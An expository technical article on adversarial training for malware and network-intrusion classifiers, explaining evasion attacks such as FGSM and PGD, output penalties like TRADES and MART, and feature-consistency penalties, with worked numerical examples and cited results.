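# Feature-consistency penalties in adversarial training and the accuracy-robustness trade-off in security classifiers

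## Evasion attacks, adversarial training and how a detector is scored

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts files, network connections or messages into malicious and benign. Someone who writes malware can keep altering a program until the classifier labels it benign. One common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on inputs they have altered in similar ways. A feature-consistency penalty is an addition to this training that pushes a neural network to compute nearly the same internal features for an input and its altered copy. Defences of this kind often make the classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs.

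Malware scanners are the most familiar example. Many rely on static analysis, which judges a program from its contents on disk, whereas dynamic analysis runs the program and monitors its actions. Static analysis by hand takes an experienced analyst anywhere from hours to weeks per program, according to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026). An automatic scanner has to be much quicker, and it often starts by turning the file into a fixed-length list of numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) released data on 3.2 million files in a format with 2,568 such numbers for each Windows program. Among other things, they record how often each byte value occurs, what the file's headers contain, which of 76 telltale strings or patterns appear, and details of any digital signature.

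A network intrusion detector does the same job for traffic. Encryption now hides much of what connections carry. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes how detectors have come to depend on flow records, which summarise a connection by its endpoints, ports, protocol and some statistics, without reading the message itself. *From Flows to Words* (2025) lists statistics such as packet and byte counts, the gaps between packets and the course of the opening handshake.

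### From input features to a probability

The numbers that describe the file or flow are the classifier's input features. A neural network passes them through layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. With one hidden layer and two classes, the whole calculation can look like this:

$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b), \qquad z = v^\top h + c, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

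Here $x$ is the vector of input features, and $h$ is the vector of internal features, which are the activations of the hidden layer. The logit $z$ is a single raw score with no fixed range, and the last formula converts it into a probability $p$ that the input is malicious. Deeper networks repeat the first step many times, so they have several sets of internal features. Networks with more than two classes produce one logit per class.

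Input features and internal features are easy to confuse, partly because "feature space" in the security literature usually means the space of input features. An engineer defines what each input feature represents, and an attacker can change its value by editing the file. Internal features have no meaning fixed in advance. Training shapes them to be useful, and they change whenever the weights change.

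Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of variables gives the rate at which the loss changes as each variable increases. A developer uses the gradient with respect to $\theta$ to change the weights so that the loss falls, but an attacker can use the gradient of the same loss with respect to $x$ to change the input so that the loss rises.

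### Attacks within a budget

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of such attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the work on linear spam filters to 2004. They credit two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradients give attackers an effective general method. One group worked on images. The other was Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), whose targets in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, included malware detectors that counted keywords in PDF files.

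Biggio and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add keywords to a PDF, because keywords are easy to add but hard to remove. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear classifier almost every time. An attacker with only 100 sample files, labelled by the target classifier, did nearly as well by training a substitute classifier to imitate the target and attacking that. Neural networks seemed much safer at first because their output was so flat around most malicious files that the gradient could not guide the attack. The attack could make progress once it included a term that pulled each file towards typical benign ones.

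An attacker with no limits could simply replace the malicious file with a harmless one, so a test needs a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make under some stated measure of size. Image researchers mostly use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A change of (0.03, −0.01, 0.02) has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.03, and the norm would still be 0.03 if a thousand more features changed by 0.03 each. This norm suits photographs, where a faint shift in every pixel is invisible, better than it suits programs, which must still run after the edit.

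Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each component of the gradient, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Their explanation for why such faint changes do so much damage is that the changes add up. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, FGSM shifts it by $\varepsilon m n$. With 2,568 input features, an average weight size of 0.1 and a budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 (the last two figures are invented), the score moves by 2.57, enough to lower a logit from 2 to −0.57 and the probability of malware from 88% to 36%. This assumes the attacker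 can move every feature freely.

For a linear model this single step is the best possible attack. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the aim of FGSM was speed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

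The symbol $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for projection: any feature that has drifted further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the edge of the budget. Suppose a feature starts at 0.50, with $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.04$. Three upward steps would take it to 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62, and the projection pulls the last value back to 0.60. (The name is confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It descends only on the loss with its sign reversed.)

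Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiments support this conjecture but can't rule out a few isolated points with a far higher loss.

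Both methods need the network's gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model and its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or just labels. Even so, recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps the architecture without the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and sends the result to the real target, as Biggio and colleagues did with their 100 files.

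### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training feeds altered inputs, with their correct labels, back into training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-altered examples equal weight in the loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a single objective, and most later work starts from it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

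For each input, the inner maximization finds the permitted change $\delta$ that gives the largest loss. The outer minimization then chooses the weights that make the average of these losses as small as possible.

In each training step, the developer takes a batch of, say, 64 files and holds the network's weights fixed while PGD alters each file's input features, starting from a random point within the budget. The 64 altered vectors replace the originals. The network classifies them, and the developer computes the average loss and its gradient with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights by a small step to reduce the loss. For the next batch, PGD computes new attacks against the updated network. With seven PGD steps, each training step needs roughly eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

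The weight update treats the altered inputs as fixed, although they also depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximisation is exact, but common networks aren't smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues had no proof for this case, but they observed that the loss on altered inputs fell steadily during training.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. In early work on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced the error rate on clean digits.

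Results were different with harder images and stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale lowered this to 87.3%, with robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. When trained only on FGSM examples at large budgets, the network overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class every time.

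The hardened network's accuracy also depended on what the attacker knew. It was 50.0% against seven-step white-box PGD, 64.2% when the altered images came from a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. Robust accuracy figures therefore mean very little unless the attack is reported with them.

Image models have improved a lot since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same budget, under a tougher standard battery of four attacks. But clean accuracy for the adversarially trained models in that category still averaged 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. Many of those comparisons use architectures that are only similar, but the gap is 7.9 points among exact matches, so the inexact matches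 don't seem to explain it.

### Counting the errors

Accuracy gives equal weight to missed malicious files and false alarms, which a security team does not consider equally serious. The table below compares the true labels with the verdicts of two invented detectors, each tested on 100 malicious and 900 benign files. This kind of table is called a confusion matrix.

| | A: alarm | A: no alarm | B: alarm | B: no alarm |
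|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious files | 96 | 4 | 69 | 31 |
| 900 benign files | 36 | 864 | 9 | 891 |

Both detectors label 960 of 1,000 files correctly, an accuracy of 96%. But the miss rate, the share of malicious files labelled benign, is 4% for A and 31% for B. The false-positive rate, the share of benign files labelled malicious, is 4% for A and 1% for B. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 96 out of 132 for A (73%) and 69 out of 78 for B (88%). A program that labels every file benign would still have an accuracy of 90%. Which detector is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how rare attacks are.

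A and B could even be the same network. The network outputs a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Each threshold yields an operating point, a pair of miss rate and false-positive rate, and a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate. The baseline detector of Joyce and colleagues, built from decision trees, misses 5.52% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015) reports a network that missed 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The miss rates are similar, but the second detector raised false alarms a tenth as often. Even that doesn't show which is better, because the two were tested on different files nearly a decade apart. The stricter setting is realistic, since Joyce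 and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need false-positive rates below 0.1%.

Good scores on clean files are also a poor guide to performance under attack. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and, where the design allowed, set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and a set of decision trees that uses EMBER features both reached 0.99 on the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware caught. The detectors then faced black-box and transfer attacks that overwrote or inserted bytes while keeping the programs working. On a scale from 0 to 1 that summarises the detection rate over growing attack budgets, the trees scored 0.80 and MalConv 0.18.

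Their robustness score counts only altered malware, whereas image researchers usually perturb every test input. Counting only malware makes sense for evasion because nobody alters a harmless program to get it blocked. The relevant measure for a detector is therefore its miss rate on altered malicious inputs at a fixed false-positive rate, which Biggio and colleagues also plotted in their PDF experiments.

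Does adding a feature-consistency penalty to adversarial training make a malware or intrusion detector miss fewer altered attacks, and how many extra errors does it cause on unaltered inputs? When it causes extra errors, can building or training the penalty differently prevent them without losing the protection?

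## Penalties on the classifier's outputs

Feature-consistency penalties grew out of an older family of methods that compare a network's outputs for an input and its altered copy. In standard adversarial training, nothing in the loss links an altered copy to the input it came from. An output penalty adds the link:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, either logits or probabilities, $x'$ is the altered copy, $D$ measures how much the two outputs differ, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The methods differ mainly in how they produce $x'$ and which distance they use.

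### From random noise to logit pairing

A neural network can make quite different predictions for a photograph and its compressed version, even when the two look identical to a person. To reduce this problem, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, added random Gaussian noise to each training image and penalised the difference between the predictions for the clean and noisy versions. They applied the ordinary classification loss only to the clean image, because training directly on noisy copies had made an image-ranking network much worse. On heavily compressed photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, stability training raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed at about 78%.

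Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations, though. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) ran PGD against a CIFAR-10 network trained this way and measured 94.64% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% under attack. The earlier FGSM example suggests why. Many tiny changes that all pushed a linear score in the same direction shifted it by 2.57. If each change had a random sign, most would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.05.

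Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had already proposed looking for the worst direction instead. Their penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence between the classifier's output distributions for the clean input and its altered copy is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Virtual adversarial training searches for the small change to the input that makes this divergence largest, then trains the network to reduce it. Because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean input, the gradient there is zero, so the search starts a tiny random step away, computes the gradient at that point and scales it up to the full perturbation budget. The weight update treats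 the clean prediction as a constant (a stop-gradient), so the gradient flows only through the prediction for the altered copy.

The penalty can be computed without labels, which makes it useful when most of the training data is unlabelled. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) used labels for only 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The error rate on clean images was 14.87%, against 18.56% for the same network with random perturbations. Even with all 50,000 labels, the penalty cut a larger network's error rate from 6.67% to 5.81%. An output penalty can therefore improve clean accuracy. But Miyato and colleagues tuned the size of the perturbation to improve predictions on ordinary images, whereas a security developer has to choose it to match what the attacker can do.

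Adversarial logit pairing brought the idea to adversarial training. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on $m$ clean images and their $m$ altered copies with the loss

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| z(x_i) - z(x'_i) \big\|_2^2$$

where $J$ is the usual cross-entropy on both sets of images and $z$ is the vector of logits. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the pairing term. Their attacks were targeted, meaning that each one aimed for a particular wrong class, and took at most ten steps.

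Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps against the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Under targeted attack, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its target class 98.6% of the time. Under untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than that of an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. This is gradient masking, in which the gradients are a poor guide for the attack although inputs that fool the network still exist. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased models, so those figures and the 0.6% may not describe the same network.

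In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also found evidence against logit pairing. They concluded that the adversarial version may provide some robustness, especially in combination with adversarial training, but far less than its inventors had claimed. They found no real protection from two variants that need less computation. One of these, clean logit pairing, pulls together the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. It is hard to see how this could teach a network to resist attacks, and the method's high scores had surprised Kannan and colleagues too.

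### TRADES

The best-known output penalty is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived from a way of splitting up errors. An attacker can get a wrong answer on an input for one of two reasons: the classifier already gets it wrong, or the classifier gets it right but some change within the budget flips the verdict. The robust error is therefore exactly the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

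The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or one minus clean accuracy. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that are within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. If a detector mislabels 5 of 100 files and an attacker can change the label of 20 of the other 95, the natural error is 5%, the boundary error is 20% and the robust error is 25%.

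Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which inputs are points on a line, cut into stretches of length $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stretch correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the points, but attacks cannot increase its error. Similarly, a security scanner that blocks every file is impossible to evade, but nobody would install it because it also blocks every harmless file.

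Training can't minimise these error rates directly, because a count of errors changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth surrogate loss $\phi$ and proved an upper bound. It applies to two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the verdict:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(\lambda f(x) f(x')\big)$$

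The left-hand side is the gap between the classifier's robust error and $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$, the lowest natural error any classifier could have. On the right, $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ is its lowest possible value. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts the difference between these two losses into a bound on the error rate. For the hinge loss, $\phi(a) = \max(0, 1-a)$, $\psi^{-1}$ leaves the difference unchanged.

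The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error. When an altered copy gets the opposite verdict, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, so their product is negative and its hinge loss is at least 1. Since each such case adds at least 1 before averaging, the average can't be smaller than the boundary error. This term doesn't use the correct label.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no bound of this kind can be tighter without assumptions about the data. When they trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007. This task is easy, with robust accuracy above 99%, so the result is weak evidence of how tight the bound would be for malware.

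For a network that outputs probabilities, the TRADES loss is usually written as

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$, and others call it $\beta$.) Getting from the theorem to a usable algorithm takes some liberties. The algorithm leaves out $\psi^{-1}$, moves the weight outside the surrogate loss, extends the method to many classes and relies on PGD to find the maximum. The theorem is a good reason to try this loss, but it doesn't guarantee the robustness of the resulting network, not least because PGD can miss the worst alteration.

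In each training step, PGD starts from the clean input plus a little random noise, for the same reason as in virtual adversarial training. It then increases the KL divergence, whereas standard adversarial training increases the loss against the correct label. The weight update uses both terms of the loss and, unlike in virtual adversarial training, changes both predictions.

Suppose a network gives a malicious file a 0.90 probability of being malware and its altered copy 0.60. The cross-entropy on the clean file is $-\ln 0.90 = 0.105$. The divergence is

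$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.60} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.40} = 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

The total loss is 0.105 + 0.226 ≈ 0.332 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 ≈ 1.463 at $\lambda = 6$. The table compares this pair of predictions for a malicious file with three other pairs, all invented.

| Malware probability, clean | Malware probability, altered | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 6 |
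|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 1.463 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.378 | 0.486 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.303 | 0.551 | 2.853 | 5.607 |

If the clean prediction drops from 0.90 to 0.70 and the altered one stays at 0.60, the detector is less confident about the clean file and no more robust to the attack. At $\lambda = 1$ the total loss rises slightly, so training would discourage this change. At $\lambda = 6$ the loss falls by two thirds. A heavy penalty can therefore favor lower confidence in correct answers, and with a high alarm threshold, a less confident detection may become a miss. In practice, the altered predictions usually improve as well. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 7.5 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

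Like logit pairing, TRADES compares one output with another, and Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that it can also mask gradients when the penalty is light. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One run had 24.4% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under a tougher battery of four attacks. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under the battery. The battery's most damaging attack on the second network was a black-box one, which is a sign of gradient masking.

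In batches of 128 images at a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs with $\lambda = 1$ and all ten with $\lambda = 3$ failed in this way, but only one of ten with $\lambda = 6$ did. Larger batches and lower learning rates also helped. Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the perturbations PGD finds during training and settles where gradient attacks cannot easily make the outputs diverge. They saw more of the problem with 100 image classes than with 10, so it may be rarer in a detector with two. Still, a developer who lowers $\lambda$ to protect clean accuracy should check that the remaining robustness is real.

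### Agreement on the wrong answer

The KL term measures how closely the two predictions agree, regardless of whether they are correct. If a detector gives a malicious file and its altered copy the same 0.10 probability of being malware, it misses both, and the penalty is zero at any $\lambda$. Only the cross-entropy on the original file, 2.303, penalizes the mistake.

The problem can be worse when the two predictions differ. If the clean file gets 0.10 and the altered copy gets 0.60, the detector catches the copy, but the penalty is 0.551, more than twice the penalty for 0.90 and 0.60. TRADES can easily produce such pairs because its attack searches for the copy whose prediction is furthest from the clean one, and when the clean prediction is wrong, the copy's prediction may well be more correct. Closing the gap then means raising the clean prediction, lowering the altered one, or both.

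Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* that matching predictions this way misguides training whenever the network misclassifies the clean input. They instead alter the input a second time, in the direction that lowers the loss, and use the prediction for this easier version as the target for the attacked copy.

An earlier response, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), keeps the clean prediction as the target. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) first tested which training images matter most. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and collected the 13% of training images that it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, treating one of these sets differently each time.

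Leaving the misclassified images unaltered during training sharply reduced robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified ones unaltered made little difference. Using a weaker attack on the misclassified images also had little effect. Adding a KL penalty for those images raised robust accuracy considerably, more than the same penalty did for the correctly classified ones.

The MART loss puts most of the penalty where this experiment found it most useful:

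$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is the probability the network gives to wrong answers on the clean input. For a malicious file, it is 0.10 if the network gives the clean file a 0.90 probability of being malicious, and 0.90 if that probability is 0.10. When the probability is 0.90 on the clean file and 0.60 on the adversarial version, with $\lambda = 6$, the factor reduces the penalty from 1.358 to 0.136.

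Reweighting alone can't fix the case in which both predictions are 0.10, since nine tenths of zero is still zero. The other term does that. BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which MART applies to the altered copy together with its correct label:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) = -\ln p_y(x') - \ln\Big(1 - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x')\Big)$$

The second logarithm grows when the network gives a high probability to any single wrong class. For the file with 0.10 in both versions, BCE is 4.605, so the loss now heavily penalizes the mistake that both versions share. MART also creates the altered copy by increasing the loss against the correct label, so the copy is unlikely to get a better prediction than the clean file.

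For a detector with two classes, BCE is just twice the ordinary cross-entropy, because the one wrong class has probability $1 - p_y(x')$ and the two logarithms are equal. Using it has the same effect on the balance of the loss as halving $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues found that replacing BCE with cross-entropy noticeably reduced robust accuracy, but their test had ten classes, and there is no reason to expect BCE to give the same benefit in a two-class malware detector.

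MART increases the consistency penalty on misclassified inputs, while the later proposal by Dong and colleagues treats that penalty as potentially harmful. The retraining experiment is the more direct evidence, and in it the penalty helped on those inputs. Dong and colleagues point out that accuracy falls faster under attack for images that are already difficult for the network, but this would be true whether or not the penalty was to blame. Both could be partly right, because a doubtful clean prediction may be a better target than none, and a corrected prediction may be better still. In MART's own comparison with TRADES on CIFAR-10, MART reached 55.6% robust accuracy and TRADES 50.3%, at almost the same clean accuracy.

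### A security example: identifying radio jamming

Researchers have also applied output penalties to security systems. *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that identifies which of eight kinds of jamming is disrupting a drone's radio link, so that the operator can choose a countermeasure. The classifier turns the received signal into a small picture of frequency against time and divides it into 100 patches.

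During training, the network processes each picture twice with the same weights. One pass uses the clean picture $x$. For the other, $\tilde{x}$, the training procedure hides a random selection of patches and adds noise. The loss for each picture is

$$L_c + 0.2\,\big\|h(x) - h(\tilde{x})\big\|^2 + 0.2\,\big\|p(x) - p(\tilde{x})\big\|^2$$

where $L_c$ is the cross-entropy, $h$ is a vector of internal features and $p$ is the vector of output probabilities. The loss thus combines an output penalty with a feature-consistency penalty. Neither pass involves an attack, so the method is closer to stability training than to TRADES. After training, only the ordinary pass remains in use, and the penalties add nothing to the cost of running the detector.

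Clean accuracy was 80.6%. Under FGSM, accuracy fell to 69.1% with a budget of 3 on the 0–255 scale, 52.6% with a budget of 8 and 40.0% with a budget of 14. Defensive distillation, an older defence, had almost the same clean accuracy but only 25.1% accuracy at a budget of 14. The most robust method uses no consistency penalty. It trains several branches on differently masked versions of the image and adds up their predictions. Its accuracy was 79.9% on clean images and 52.4% at a budget of 14.

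These results are encouraging but weak evidence for output penalties. The experiments don't test the output term separately from the feature term, so either could be responsible for the gain. FGSM is the easiest white-box attack to resist, and Wang and colleagues report no results for PGD, the attack that reduced the accuracy of stability training to 0.15% on CIFAR-10.

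## Penalties on internal features

Output penalties compare two predictions. A feature-consistency penalty compares what a hidden layer computes on the way to them. Papers on the subject usually write $z$ for the internal features of the clean input and $z'$ for those of its altered copy (in the earlier formulas, $z$ stood for the logits). The general loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, D(z, z')$$

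The first term trains the network on unaltered files and the second on altered ones. The last term grows with the distance $D$ between the two sets of internal features. It doesn't use the correct label and would be useless on its own, because a network that computes the same features for every file has a penalty of zero but can't distinguish malware from other files.

If $z$ and $z'$ were identical, the later layers would receive the same input for both versions of a file and produce the same verdict. In practice, training only brings the features closer together. How much this protects the verdict depends on the measure of distance and on how the later layers process the remaining difference.

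### One training step

For a batch of 64 files, a training step looks like this:

1. PGD alters the input features of all 64 files, as in standard adversarial training.
2. The network processes the 64 clean vectors and the 64 altered ones with the same weights, and the program stores the chosen layer's activations for both.
3. The program computes the two cross-entropies and the distance between $z$ and $z'$ for each file, and averages each of them over the batch.
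4. It adds the averages, with the distance multiplied by $\lambda$, and back-propagates the total to update the weights.

This takes one more pass through the network than standard adversarial training, because the clean files need a pass too.

The penalty's gradient trains only the chosen layer and the layers before it. Later layers learn only from the cross-entropies. For squared distance, the gradient is $2(z'-z)$ with respect to the altered features $z'$ and $-2(z'-z)$ with respect to the clean features $z$, so the penalty pulls each towards the other with equal strength. To have the penalty pull only the altered features, a developer can apply a stop-gradient to $z$.

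Many methods vary this setup. *THAT* ("two head adversarial training"; Wu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) omits the clean cross-entropy and takes the clean features from a second network with fixed weights. *MOREL* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024) replaces both cross-entropies with the TRADES or MART loss, which adds an output penalty to the feature penalty.

### Choosing the layer

The penalty is usually applied to the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, as a compromise. If it is applied to an early layer, the many layers that follow can amplify a small remaining difference. If it is applied to the logits, it is just logit pairing.

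Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, looked for evidence to support this choice. At each layer of several trained networks, they gave every test image the label of the training image with the most similar internal features. In the first layer, this nearest-neighbour classifier was about equally accurate on clean and PGD-altered images. In deeper layers its accuracy on altered images fell behind, and at the penultimate layer its results nearly matched the network's own. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training, the classifier correctly labelled 81.8% of clean images and 47.8% of altered ones, compared with 83.8% and 49.2% for the network. The damage is therefore visible in the penultimate features, which is a good reason to measure it there, although a penalty on an earlier layer might still be better at preventing it.

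There is also a mathematical argument for the penultimate layer. Only one linear step remains after it, so for a two-class detector with final weights $v$, the change in the logit has a simple limit:

$$|v^\top z - v^\top z'| \;\le\; \|v\|\,\|z - z'\|$$

The right-hand side depends on both the size of the weights and the distance between the features, but the penalty acts only on the distance.

Wu and colleagues give a reason to penalize differences in internal features rather than in outputs. The KL divergence in TRADES sums over every class, and on ImageNet nearly all of the 1,000 classes have tiny probabilities that don't affect the prediction but can dominate the sum. When they added a KL penalty to standard adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 71.1%, but accuracy under 1,000-step PGD fell from 42.1% to zero. This argument doesn't apply to a two-class malware detector,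 which has no long tail of unlikely classes.

Developers can also penalise several layers at once, or let training set a separate weight for each layer. A plain sum of squared distances across layers depends mostly on the layers with the largest activations.

### Choosing the distance

Three common measures are the squared Euclidean distance, the cosine distance and the relative change:

$$\|z-z'\|^2, \qquad 1-\frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}, \qquad \frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{\|z\|^2}$$

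The cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Relative change is the squared distance divided by the squared length of the clean vector. The table gives all three measures for some invented features.

| Clean features | Altered features | Squared distance | Cosine distance | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
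| (3, 4, 100) | (4, 3, 100) | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| (6, 8) | (3, 4) | 25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Suppose the final weights are (−1, 1) and there is no bias. In the first row, the clean file gets a logit of −3 + 4 = 1 and the altered copy gets −1, so the probability of malware drops from 73% to 27% and the attack succeeds. With final weights of (1, 1), both logits would be 7 and the same feature change would be harmless. All three measures have the same values in both cases because they don't depend on the final weights.

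The second row is the first with both vectors multiplied by 0.1. If the next layer's weights are ten times larger, (−10, 10), the logits are still 1 and −1, so the predictions don't change and the same attacks succeed. The cosine distance is also unchanged, but the squared distance falls from 2 to 0.02. A network can therefore reduce a Euclidean penalty a hundredfold without becoming more robust. In the inequality above, the increase in one factor offsets the decrease in the other.

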